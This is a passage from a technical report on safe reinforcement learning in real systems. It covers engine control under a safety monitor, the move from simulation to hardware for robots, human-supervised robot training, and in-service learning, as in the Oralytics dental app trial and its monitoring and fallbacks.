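#### Timing

The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, and the monitor ran on an industrial controller built for real-time work. Going from measurement to action took 13 milliseconds. To make this possible, the controller predicted how the pressure would fall over the rest of the piston's stroke, and so calculated the cycle's load before the stroke ended.

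The Raspberry Pi usually delivered its action within 3 milliseconds, but its operating system can't guarantee this. Bedei and colleagues allowed 9 milliseconds, which was enough in more than 99.9% of cycles, and the safety monitor was the fallback for the rest.

The policy stayed fixed during each episode. The Raspberry Pi updated it afterwards, using data from the latest episode and samples from the replay buffer.

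#### Results

The learner started untrained, and its reward stopped improving after about 50,000 cycles. Those cycles took 1.1 hours of engine running, or about 2 hours including pauses for updates, valve faults and misfires.

The monitor intervened often at first. In cycles with a target load of 3 bar and a particular type of preceding combustion, 88.5% of the learner's proposals fell outside the permitted region after 2,000 cycles. This share dropped to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. Without the monitor, the engine would have received most of those early proposals unchanged.

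Some violations occurred during training. Bedei and colleagues describe them as minor and attribute them mainly to chance variation and the tolerance. They show the distribution of pressure readings in the first and last 1,000 cycles, with far fewer violations at the end, but don't give the total number of violations. The engine survived, so the monitor evidently protected it, but the engine's survival doesn't establish how often a learner under such a monitor breaks the limit.

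They then tested the finished policy without exploration noise and compared it with an existing controller, a neural network trained on the 68,000 measured cycles.

| | Reinforcement learning | Existing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the load (root mean square) | 0.1374 bar | 0.107 bar |
| Cycles that exceeded the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Mean excess, in bar per degree | 0.61 | 1.18 |
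| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The learned policy followed the target load slightly less accurately than the existing controller. Part of the error arises because the ethanol injector can't open for less than 0.08 milliseconds, so the amount of ethanol jumps from zero to a minimum dose. The policy didn't fully learn to compensate for this jump with gasoline. The policy kept to the pressure limit far better, but this was easy to do because the existing controller had no means of taking the limit into account.

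#### Switching off the monitor

In the ethanol experiment, the learner had to enter a region the map didn't cover, so Bedei and colleagues switched the monitor off. They relied on the policy they had already trained, reduced the exploration noise and let the policy change slowly over 120,000 cycles.

The ethanol share came close to the 50% target, but the typical load error rose from 0.139 to 0.237 bar. In test episodes, the number of cycles above the pressure limit fell from 159 at the start to 64 halfway through and 4 at the end. The starting policy came from the first experiment and had exceeded the limit only 19 times in its earlier test. Bedei and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

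The experiment shows that gradual changes can work without a monitor, but it was a single successful run. The team writes that one unsuitable control input "can severely damage" the machine.

### An accelerator and a heat pump

Scomparin and colleagues protected their accelerator by keeping the episodes short. Strong magnets help bring new electrons into the ring, but they also make the electrons already there swing from side to side. The learner had to stop this oscillation with much weaker pushes, one per turn. An untrained policy made the oscillation worse and could eventually have lost the beam. The team therefore limited each episode to 2,048 turns, less than a thousandth of a second, which was too short for the learner to lose the beam.

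This requires knowing only how long the beam can survive bad control. It works when damage takes time to build up and the system recovers between episodes. It doesn't protect an engine that a single bad combustion can damage.

After training, the policies damped the oscillation faster than the conventional filter used for comparison. Falls in the beam current of up to 20% between training runs made little difference to the final reward. The 100 episodes of one run took only 0.076 seconds of interaction with the beam, while computing the same number of steps in a simple simulator took 17.6 seconds. But training took 260 seconds in total on the machine and only 137 in the simulator, because the real episodes had to wait for the magnets and for data transfers. The team also used the simulator beforehand to check the algorithm and the choice of inputs, which made it what Jiang calls a rehearsal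 simulator.

Garg and colleagues worked on a simpler problem, controlling a heat pump. The learner chose one setting, how many degrees the refrigerant cools below its condensation temperature, and each trial was independent. The aim was to cool the cabin as efficiently as possible without exceeding a pressure limit.

The learner began at 15 degrees, which the team knew to be safe, and then tried 12 and 18. It fitted a Gaussian process to the measured efficiency to identify the most informative settings. A barrier function calculated from the measurements indicated how close each trial came to the pressure limit. Its value rose at 18 degrees, so the learner restricted its search to settings between 3 and 18. After seven trials it settled on 14.8 degrees, close to the true optimum of 14.4. The pressure would have reached the limit at 21.2 degrees, a setting the learner never tried.

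The learner needed seven or eight trials in each of three operating conditions. It violated no limits and came within about 2% of the best possible efficiency. Garg and colleagues estimate that their approach reduces total calibration time by 69% compared with the usual process, mainly because it avoids building and tuning detailed simulations.

Garg and colleagues describe the method as working without a prior model of the system, but it relied on more than the safe starting point. The Gaussian process used parameters fitted to an earlier sweep through settings from 3 to 30 degrees, some of which pushed the pressure over its limit, and the vehicle's existing safety software handled two other limits. A team with a new vehicle would have no such sweep, and doing one would take up some of the time saved. The researchers plan to move this kind of learning onto the road, where it would become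 in-service learning.

### Safe exploration methods from 2026

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both want the learner to find a nearly optimal policy while staying within its cost limit in every training episode. Both methods learn a model of the system and its uncertainty, but they use it differently.

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, combines confidence bounds with a backup controller. It starts with a cautious policy, called the policy prior, that may come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the learner takes this action and the prior then takes over. The learner may act only if the total is below the budget $d$:

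$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Suppose the cost budget is 10 and the episode has already used 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, after discounting, is 3, the total is 9 and the learner can proceed. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the prior takes over.

Between episodes, the learner trains in its learned model. Each simulated attempt ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can do better safely.

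Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, uses no backup controller. It samples possible versions of the system from the uncertain model and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in all of them. Each policy must also visit situations where the model is uncertain, so that every episode provides enough new information. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet this requirement.

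The guarantee holds if at least one of the sampled versions is close to the real system. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being close enough, the chance that none of the $M$ samples is close enough is $(1 - p)^M$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large but say that far fewer are enough in practice. For complex tasks, both methods replace the Gaussian process with a small group of neural networks, so the proofs support the approach but don't strictly cover those experiments.

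| | SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | A policy that is safe in every plausible version of the system, and bounds on how the system behaves | At least one such policy, and similar bounds |
| Simulated evidence | Five tasks in which the prior came from a different version of the system, one with a prior trained on 2 million recorded steps, and one with camera images | Swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and further tests of the neural-network version on two benchmark collections, SafetyGym and RWRL |
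| Hardware evidence | A remote-controlled car, five runs, with a prior trained in a simulator | A remote-controlled car, three runs, starting from recorded real driving |
| Hardware result | About twice the prior's reward, within the cost limit | More reward than the prior, within the cost limit |

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks with mismatched systems. On each task, its rewards equalled or exceeded those of the other methods that stayed within the limit. Vignola and colleagues tested a policy that had to be safe only in the average version of the system. It broke the limit on both the pendulum task and the cart task, whereas SBSRL did not. The same change led to higher costs on the real car. These results are evidence that the pessimism helps keep the policy safe, and that the tasks aren't so easy that any method would pass.

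There is much less evidence from hardware. In both projects, the car had to drive around tyres to reach a goal, with 60 control steps a second and delays in its sensors and motors. Even if all five SOOPER runs stayed within the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a violation per run would be 45%. For three runs without a violation, it would be 63%. The projects share several authors, so their results don't count as independent confirmation, and neither project compared the two methods on the real car.

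Both methods limit the expected cost of an episode. In SBSRL's hardware test, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a budget above zero could permit a light bump in every episode or an occasional hard crash. Both teams list limits on individual states as future work, which an engine would need if it couldn't survive a single bad combustion. They also list learning without resets, which a plant would need if it couldn't return to its starting point after every attempt.

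## Moving from simulation or records to the real system

Most practical projects combine data sources, because simulators can be wrong, records have gaps, and real attempts are slow and can cause damage. Of the two remote-controlled cars just described, one started from a policy trained in a simulator and the other from recorded driving.

When a project switches from one data source to another, the risk changes even if the policy, the algorithm and the reward stay the same. A mistake that only reset the simulation can damage a real car. The policy also encounters situations that were inaccurate in the earlier source or missing from it, while its value estimates are still based on that source. The absence of failures in the earlier stage is therefore weak evidence that the next stage will be safe.

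### How further training can ruin a policy

If a simulator-trained policy works poorly on a real robot, continuing to train it there can make it worse, even though the data are now correct. This finding comes from As and colleagues, who carried out more than 100 training runs on three robots. An arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using small greyscale images, a four-legged robot had to follow joystick commands, and a race car had to park at a goal as quickly as possible.

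The policies for the arm, the car and the four-legged robot all succeeded in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm reached the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its goal because the simulator modelled drifting inaccurately. The team had deliberately made the four-legged robot's task harder by training it on a narrower range of speeds than usual. A policy trained on the full range, in 8,192 randomized copies of the simulator, walked well on the hardware without further training, so training on the hardware isn't always necessary.

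The learners used SAC, which trains a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network that serves as the policy. Each actor update shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated Q-values.

Suppose the critic gives late, hard braking a value of 10 because the simulated tyres grip well. On the real floor the car slides past the goal, and the manoeuvre is worth only 4. The critic lowers that estimate, but it may still overrate a similar manoeuvre the car has never tried. The actor then shifts towards that manoeuvre, the next episode takes the car into even less familiar states, and the critic has more to correct. This is the loop that As and colleagues call the "downward spiral". They reproduced it with a simulated car by changing the physics slightly between the two stages of training. With standard SAC, the critic's overestimates spread as performance fell.

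An online learner can correct its overestimates by trying the actions, but here the policy keeps moving to new actions before the critic has corrected its estimates. On a real robot, each correction requires the robot to try the action.

### A recipe for switching to hardware

The remedy proposed by As and colleagues uses standard techniques. One is to keep old data and mix them with the new. Old data make up half of each training batch at the start, and their share then falls to zero. They can come from the simulator or from earlier runs on the robot. Simulated data keep the critic from changing too abruptly at first, but the learner has to phase them out because they contain the simulator's errors.

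If no old data are available, the robot can run the unchanged policy and store the results before training starts. This "warm start" took 20 episodes on the arm and 5 on each of the other robots.

Second, the actor changes slowly. The learner updates it once for every 20 critic updates and uses a low learning rate, so each update is small. After each episode, the critic gets 1,250 updates, so the actor gets 62.

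#### The bound on critic error

A short calculation explains why the delay helps. Let $e$ be the critic's error, measured as the distance between its parameters and the values they would settle at if the policy and the data stayed fixed. If each critic update multiplies this error by at most $q$, where $q < 1$, then after $M$ updates at most $q^M$ of it is left. The actor then takes a step based on a critic that is still slightly wrong. The distance between the actor's new parameters $\theta$ and those it would have reached with a settled critic, $\theta^{\text{eq}}$, is at most

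$$\|\theta - \theta^{\text{eq}}\| \le \beta\, \|C\|\, q^M\, \|e\|$$

Here $\beta$ is the actor's learning rate and $C$ measures how strongly critic errors affect the actor's update.

If $q = 0.9$, the critic's error falls to 90% of its original size after one update and to about 12% after 20. Waiting for 20 updates instead of one makes the bound about 7 times smaller. In their simulated tests, As and colleagues also cut the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001, which makes the bound another 30 times smaller.

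The value of 0.9 is only an illustration. If $q$ were 0.999, 20 updates would remove 2% of the error. The derivation also uses a linear approximation that holds only when the critic is already close to where it would settle, and a large gap between simulation and reality may put it far from that point. The bound is most useful as an explanation of why the recipe's parts work together. Old data keep $e$ small, the delay shrinks the remaining error, and the low learning rate limits that error's effect on the policy.

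#### What the ablations found

As and colleagues then removed parts of the recipe to see which ones mattered. When they updated the actor after every critic update, with the same learning rate for both, none of the three robots improved, even after a warm start. This test changed both the delay between actor updates and the learning rate, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Without the warm start, performance dropped clearly on the four-legged robot and the car, but the arm still learned well. Reusing data from earlier hardware runs improved learning on all three robots. On the arm and the car, starting with a larger share of new data in the mix improved performance but made training less stable.

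With the full recipe, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts.

These results measure reward, and "stable" here means that performance didn't collapse. A robot can collect more reward each episode and still fall over sometimes. A person reset the robots by hand and stood by to intervene for safety, so the experiments don't show what would have happened without supervision. The bound doesn't guarantee safety either, because it limits how far an update moves the actor's parameters, and a small change in parameters can turn a near miss into a collision.

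### From records to new attempts

A policy trained on records can also get worse when it starts to collect its own data. One cause is the pessimism that protected it during offline training. *H2O+* (2023) points out that a learner with conservative value estimates has to "unlearn" them before it can improve further.

Suppose the operators' usual action is worth 10, but conservative training has left its estimate at 4. Another action, absent from the records, is worth 6 and has an estimate of 1. The policy correctly chooses the usual action. Once the learner tries the other action, its estimate rises towards 6, and the policy switches to this worse action when the estimate passes 4. The policy switches back only when new data have raised the estimate for the usual action as well. A benchmark graph would show a temporary dip in performance, during which a real plant would be running a worse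 controller than the one the team started with.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by skipping offline training. Its method, RLPD, starts with an untrained policy and learns online from the first step, but it takes half of every training batch from the old records and half from new experience.

RLPD draws half of each training batch from old records, which matters because those records can be scarce. Suppose a team has 2,000 recorded transitions and the robot has collected 50,000 new ones. If the learner sampled from one combined store, under 4% of each batch would be old. With RLPD, half is old, so the learner uses each recorded transition 25 times as often as each new one.

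Mixing alone wasn't enough. On difficult tasks, the value estimates sometimes grew without limit, because the network extrapolated wildly to actions it had no data on. RLPD therefore uses layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in the network's last hidden layer so that their combined size can't exceed a fixed amount. If $w$ stands for the output weights and $\psi(s,a)$ for the normalized layer, then

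$$|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|$$

for every action, including those outside the data. An unfamiliar action can still have too high an estimate, but not an absurdly high one. Ball and colleagues chose this over a conservative penalty because it doesn't discourage the learner from exploring. Together with several Q-functions and more updates per step, it made RLPD up to 2.5 times as good as earlier methods on simulated benchmarks.

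Exploring this freely is risky on a real machine. The records speed up learning, but they don't make the first attempts safer, because an untrained policy chooses those actions. A separate safeguard has to keep the robot operating safely until the policy improves.

### Robots that practise under supervision

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system based on RLPD. Training on each task starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and uses a 3D mouse to take over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. The learner stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own data, so it samples them more often. For tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limits the robot's movements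 so that even random actions are tolerable.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, which included inserting memory cards into a computer motherboard, assembling shelves and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Eleven of the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours. Policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases with the same amount of human demonstrations and corrections. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

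The corrections mattered most on hard tasks. Without them, and with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, the robot still flipped an object in a pan every time. But it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three. The robot also needed less help as training went on, and in the runs that Luo and colleagues plot, interventions eventually stopped.

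Human help can distort what the robot learns. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that end in success because these cause the learner to overestimate values, presumably by crediting the robot's earlier moves with a result the person achieved. Supervision also works only when a person can react in time. An operator can stop an arm drifting towards a motherboard but is too slow to prevent a single bad combustion in an engine.

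#### Postponing the riskiest stage

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) put off constant online learning until the policy is already good. Their robots first imitate human demonstrations, then alternate between collecting data with a fixed policy and retraining on everything gathered so far, and finish with on-policy learning. Lei and colleagues call the middle stage "iterative offline RL", but in this report's terms it is growing-batch learning, and therefore online.

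| Stage | Real episodes, all tasks | Hours | Successful tests after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 804 | 12.5 | 271 of 400 |
| Alternating collection and retraining | 3,965 | 45.3 | 367 of 400 |
| On-policy learning | 3,037 | 39.5 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The eight tasks included folding towels and boxes, pouring, and loading an orange juicer. During the middle stage, a gate tests each proposed update by running the new policy in a learned model of the task and adding up the Q-values along the way. It accepts the policy only if the total is at least 5% higher than the current policy's. This filters out many bad updates before they reach the robot, but the model and the Q-values come from the same data as the policy, so an error they share can let a bad update through.

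*A Practical Way to Classify RL* also reserves frequent online updates for models whose smaller, checked improvements are approaching a limit. Some reasons for waiting are practical. Lei and colleagues describe the last stage as the most demanding on real hardware because it involves tuning, resets and approvals.

A thousand successes in a thousand tests is impressive, but the total covers eight tasks and two versions of the policy. The longest series for one task and version was 250 towel folds, and a policy that fails on average once in 100 attempts would still have an 8% chance of completing 250 without a failure. The robots also failed often before reaching this result. Even at the 8% failure rate measured after the middle stage, that stage's 3,965 attempts would have included over 300 failures. The method suited these tasks because a badly folded towel does no harm, but it would not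 suit a reactor.

#### Less practice and less help

*Res-HIL* (2026) reduces the practice that a robot needs. The robot starts with a pretrained policy, and people guide it during online training. After 10 minutes of this training, it succeeded in 100% of trials on an easy peg-insertion task and 92% on a cable task that used three cameras. With the same training time, HIL-SERL succeeded in 90% and 0%, and it never learned either of the two cable tasks. In its final form, Res-HIL succeeded in at least 88% of trials on each of the five tasks.

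*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human operator with automatic interventions. Its system, AutoSERL, reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. This saves labour, but training time doesn't show whether AutoSERL would detect a danger that a person would see. Each paper compares its own method with someone else's, and HIL-SERL's results depend partly on how well the operator intervenes.

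### Choosing between a simulation and an experiment

The projects so far use one data source and then move on to another. In *Virtual vs. Real*, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) instead let the algorithm switch back and forth. They tuned two settings of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. For each trial, the algorithm chooses which settings to test and whether to test them in a simulator or on the real cart.

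It treats the real cost of a setting as the simulated cost plus an unknown error, and estimates both with a Gaussian process. A simulation reduces the uncertainty about the first part only, while an experiment measures the sum directly. The algorithm then picks the trial with the most expected information per unit of effort:

$$\max_{\theta,\; i}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta H_i(\theta)\right]}{t_i}$$

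Here $\theta$ stands for the settings, $i$ is either the simulator or the real cart, $\Delta H_i$ is the reduction in uncertainty about which settings are best, and $t_i$ is the effort, which was 1 second for a simulation and 30 for an experiment.

Suppose an experiment would provide 0.9 units of information, or 0.03 per second. A one-second simulation that provides only 0.05 units is the better choice because it provides more information per second. After several simulations, the next one may provide only 0.02 units, and the algorithm then moves to the cart. It can return to the simulator if simulation becomes the better choice again.

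In ten runs, this method needed an average of 2.7 experiments and 11.9 simulations, compared with 3.5 experiments for a version without the simulator. That saved little time, about 93 seconds of trials instead of 105, but the controllers it found had a 33% lower cost on average, and all of them kept the pole up. The version without the simulator failed to find a working controller in 4 of 10 runs. In the run that Marco and colleagues describe in detail, the early simulations ruled out settings that would have dropped the pole, so the algorithm never tested them on the cart.

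A second controller, poor but reliable, balanced the pole between experiments. It took over automatically as soon as a test became unstable.

Choosing by information per unit of effort explicitly accounts for the effort of real trials, which Marco and colleagues note can include wear as well as time. But the method assigns the same effort to every real trial. A gentle test and one that might wreck the cart both count as 30 seconds, and the more dangerous one may well be more informative. A team with fragile equipment would need to make the effort depend on the settings, or rule out dangerous settings separately.

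### Training on records and a simulator together

A team that can't experiment on the real system may still have both records and an imperfect simulator. *When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced H2O, which trains on both at once. The learner acts freely in the simulator, and the records show where the simulator is wrong.

H2O gives each simulated transition a weight equal to how likely the outcome is on the real system, divided by how likely it is in the simulator. Nobody knows these probabilities, but a program can learn to tell real transitions from simulated ones. Let $p$ be its estimate that a transition is real when it sees only the state and action, and $p'$ its estimate when it also sees the next state. As *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) explains, the weight is then

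$$\frac{P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)} = \frac{p'\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-p')}$$

Suppose a simulated car brakes and stops within a metre. The state and action alone don't show whether the car is real, so the estimated probability that it is real is $p = 0.5$. Real cars rarely stop so quickly, so including the outcome lowers the estimate to $p' = 0.2$. The weight is $0.2 \times 0.5 / (0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.25$, so the transition counts a quarter as much as normal. H2O also lowers the value estimates for simulated actions where the gap between simulator and records is large.

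Another approach corrects the simulator instead of discounting it. HyMOPO, in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024), learns to predict the difference between the simulator's prediction and the recorded outcome for each recorded action. If the simulator predicts 60 degrees and the record has 57, the correction is −3 degrees.

Neither method acts on the real system during training, but both depend on the records to reveal the simulator's errors. If the records include no hard braking on ice, they can't show that the simulator models it wrongly. *H2O+* adds that H2O's estimate of the gap takes a lot of computation and is prone to error, and that H2O's conservatism can hinder learning from the simulator. The 2025 paper on multi-fidelity learning extends H2O to several simulators and chooses among them by the information they provide,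 much as Marco and colleagues' algorithm chose between the simulator and the cart.

### Using a simulator to learn how to explore

All these methods aim to get a good final policy from the simulator. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that a simulator may be more useful for learning how to explore. They prove that for a certain class of tasks, exploration policies learned in a simulator can make learning on the real system exponentially more efficient, even when the simulator's best policy fails there.

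For example, in the 10-step combination lock, a simulator that has the wrong action at step 7 can still be right about how to reach that step. If the learner follows the simulated path to a randomly chosen step and tries a random action there, one attempt in 10 tests step 7, and one in 4 of those picks the right action. The learner therefore solves the task after about 40 attempts on average, compared with about a million if it chose every action at random.

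The simulator therefore only has to be accurate enough to bring the learner to informative situations, which is easier than modeling everything correctly. In a safety-critical system, however, nobody has checked those situations. An exploration policy is designed to reach them and try different actions there, so it needs tighter limits on the real system than a policy meant to perform well.

### What to check at each switch

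Before first running a policy on the real system, engineers should check whether the records or simulator used to train it covered the situations it will face. If it was trained on records, they can compare its proposed actions with those recorded in similar states. If it was trained in a simulator, they need real measurements of the conditions it encounters.

The warm start used by As and colleagues provides another check with little extra work. While the robot runs the unchanged policy, engineers can compare the critic's predicted returns with the actual returns. If the critic predicts 80 and the actual return is 55, its estimates are too high, and updating the policy with them risks starting the downward spiral. The comparison covers only the actions that the policy takes, so a good match doesn't show that the critic's estimates are accurate for other actions.

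Engineers should limit the policy's early actions directly. Force limits like those in HIL-SERL, lower speeds, shorter episodes and safety filters all work from the first step. A low learning rate doesn't replace them, because it slows changes to the policy but doesn't stop a dangerous action that the policy already favours. Engineers can relax the limits as evidence accumulates, but each relaxation is another switch because it exposes the policy to new conditions.

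In *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues separate three steps that teams can easily treat as one: validating a newly trained policy, releasing it, and activating it on a robot. Separating them lets engineers stop at each step and makes activation easier to undo.

To go back to the previous policy, a team needs a copy of it and a rule, set in advance, for when to switch. Suppose the old policy succeeds 90% of the time, and the team decides to return to it if the new one fails at least four times in ten attempts. A new policy that is as good as the old one would trigger the rule only about 1% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would trigger it about 62% of the time. If a single failure could injure someone, the rule has to be based on warning signs instead, such as a pressure close to its limit.

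If training resumes from the old policy, the team should also restore the critic, the stored data and the optimizer's settings from the same moment. Otherwise, the old policy would start learning from the new critic's estimates, which caused the problem. Like any backup controller, the old policy can help only if it can handle the state the system is in when it takes over. Marco and colleagues' backup controller could steady a wobbling pole, but restoring an earlier policy cannot repair physical damage such as a burst pipe.

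## Learning that continues after release

Restoring an old policy helps only while somebody is watching the new one. Once a system is released, the people who trained it may be far away, so they have to decide beforehand whether to let its policy keep changing.

How a team trains a policy doesn't determine whether the policy keeps learning after release. A team can train a policy on real hardware and freeze it at release, or train one in a simulator and let it keep learning in service. Control engineers usually use "online learning" to mean learning in service.

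A frozen policy's parameters are fixed, but it still reacts to sensor readings, and one with a memory, like some of Gronauer's drone policies, may even adapt in flight. In-service learning changes the parameters, which determine how the policy turns readings into actions.

### The case for continuing

Machines change as they wear. If a valve loses 1% of its flow each month, it passes 11% less after a year, but the policy learned to control it at its original flow. Units of the same machine also differ from the start, as the two copies of the Atari robot did.

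*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) gives differences between users and changing conditions as the main reasons to let a health app learn while people use it. A policy trained on last year's patients may work badly for this year's, and more data from last year would not reveal the problem.

The reasons for learning after release are strongest when the change is large and unforeseeable. Engineers who know that valves wear, for example, can instead train with domain randomization and release a frozen policy.

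### The case against

When a policy keeps learning after release, the version that is running is no longer the one that passed the tests. If the policy changes every week, each version is replaced before it could complete a three-week test like the one needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Trella and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine. They write that an online algorithm can be validated only once the trial is over. When training is offline, people can check that it has converged and ask clinicians to evaluate the result before anyone uses it.

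The policy's actions also determine what data it gets next. Suppose an evening reminder works 60% of the time, while sending nothing works 50% of the time. A learner that gives up on evening reminders if its first three fail has a $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, chance of doing so. It then collects no more evidence about evening reminders, so further data won't correct the mistake.

A learner's actions can also change the people or equipment it learns from. Someone who gets too many reminders starts to ignore them, and the learner's estimates may then indicate that this person never responded to reminders. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives video recommendations as a larger example, because they influence what people go on to watch.

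A poorly chosen reward can add to the problem. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health app that rewards its learning algorithm when a user opens the app soon after a notification. At first, opening the app is a reasonable proxy for practising the healthy behaviour. But if a user later responds to a notification by practising without opening the app, the algorithm records a failure. It may then send too few notifications late in the study, when they are still useful as reminders.

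A company that retrains its model by hand gets the same feedback, only more slowly. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". They propose that developers of reinforcement learning systems keep a "Reward Report", which records what the system optimises, which feedback the designers considered, and when they must revise the report based on how the system performs.

### Three ways to run a released policy

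| | Frozen policy | Scheduled retraining with approval | Continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a team can test before use | The policy itself | Each new policy | The update procedure, the limits on actions and the fallbacks |
| How long a policy's test results apply | Until conditions change | Until the next update, or until conditions change | Only until the next update |
| Response to wear or new users | None, beyond what the policy learned before release | Delayed until the next approved version | Fastest |

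Scheduled retraining is growing-batch learning carried on after release. Each approval is another chance to let a bad policy through, so this compromise is less safe than it looks. Suppose one retrained policy in 10 is dangerous and the approval test catches 95% of those. Each update then has a 0.5% chance of putting a dangerous policy into service. With monthly updates, the chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 6%. With weekly updates it is 23%, unless the team also improves the test.

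If a system updates continuously, there is no time to approve each new policy. The team can still test the update procedure in a simulator and use a safeguard, such as a safety filter, to enforce limits whatever the learner does. This can be enough if even the worst policy within those limits would be acceptable. If not, I can't see how evidence about earlier policies could replace a test of the current one.

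### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is an example of continuous updating in practice. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, about an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the learner decided whether to send a prompt.

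The learner was a contextual bandit, which chooses an action for the current situation without modelling how that action affects later situations. This amounts to setting the discount rate $\gamma$ to zero. With only 140 decisions per person and noisy data, the team doubted that a fuller model would learn anything reliable. To account for annoyance, they put a cost into the reward:

$$R = \min(B - P,\; 180) - C$$

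Here $B$ is the number of seconds a participant brushes, $P$ is the number of seconds they press too hard, and $C$ is a penalty for sending a prompt to someone who has recently had many. If a participant brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them, and $C$ is 10, the reward is 100.

Every Sunday morning, the learning algorithm updated one shared model with all participants' data. In simulations based on the trial, the average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with a shared model and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each participant. Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worthwhile, though the gain was small.

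#### What the team fixed in advance

The trial's funding rules required the team to register the intervention, including the algorithm, beforehand. Improvised changes would have made it hard to know what treatment the participants had received. The team therefore let the policy change only by a procedure fixed in advance.

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team set up its learning algorithm. The team used prior data and expert knowledge to choose the inputs, the form of the reward and the starting estimates. They used a simulator to choose other settings, including whether to share data between participants. They built the simulator from data on 31 people in an earlier study who had received no prompts, so the data couldn't show how anyone responds to one. The starting estimates came from a pilot with nine participants. The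 algorithm used them unchanged until the first update after the 15th participant had joined, which the team expected to take about six weeks.

The probability of sending a prompt also had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8. Over 140 decisions, the learner would therefore send about 28 prompts even if its estimates strongly indicated that they were useless, and about 112 if its estimates strongly indicated that they were useful. This kept evidence coming in about both actions, which prevents the problem of the abandoned evening reminder. The limits applied to every policy the learner could reach, so the team could assess them before the trial began.

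#### Monitoring and fallbacks

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of alarm. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing actions properly, and green ones need only documentation. Software emailed the developers about many faults, and staff checked a dashboard every day.

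Three fallbacks took over when something failed:

| Problem | Fallback | Use during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The phone couldn't get a new schedule | Follow the last schedule stored on the phone | Four days, affecting 23 or 24 participants each day |
| The learner couldn't build a schedule | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 | Three days, affecting one to five participants |
| Data were missing or malformed | Store the data but leave them out of updates | Eight days, affecting one participant each day |

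The first fallback worked because every morning the learner produced a schedule for all of a participant's remaining days. The schedule used current information for that day, estimates for the next two weeks and random choices after that.

The monitoring never detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits, but early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learner was working correctly, but another program had sent out blank schedules because it hadn't waited long enough for the learner's output. Although the affected participants missed their prompts, the team classed this as a green problem because the fault lay outside the algorithm. An engineering fault also spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

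A second trial, of MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use, had similar trouble. The app updated its policy daily for 122 participants. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning algorithm did not receive the new list, and one participant got the decision meant for another. The developers corrected the software within a day. In both trials, most of the reported failures came from the connections between programs, so testing the learning algorithm alone would have missed them.

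#### Did it learn?

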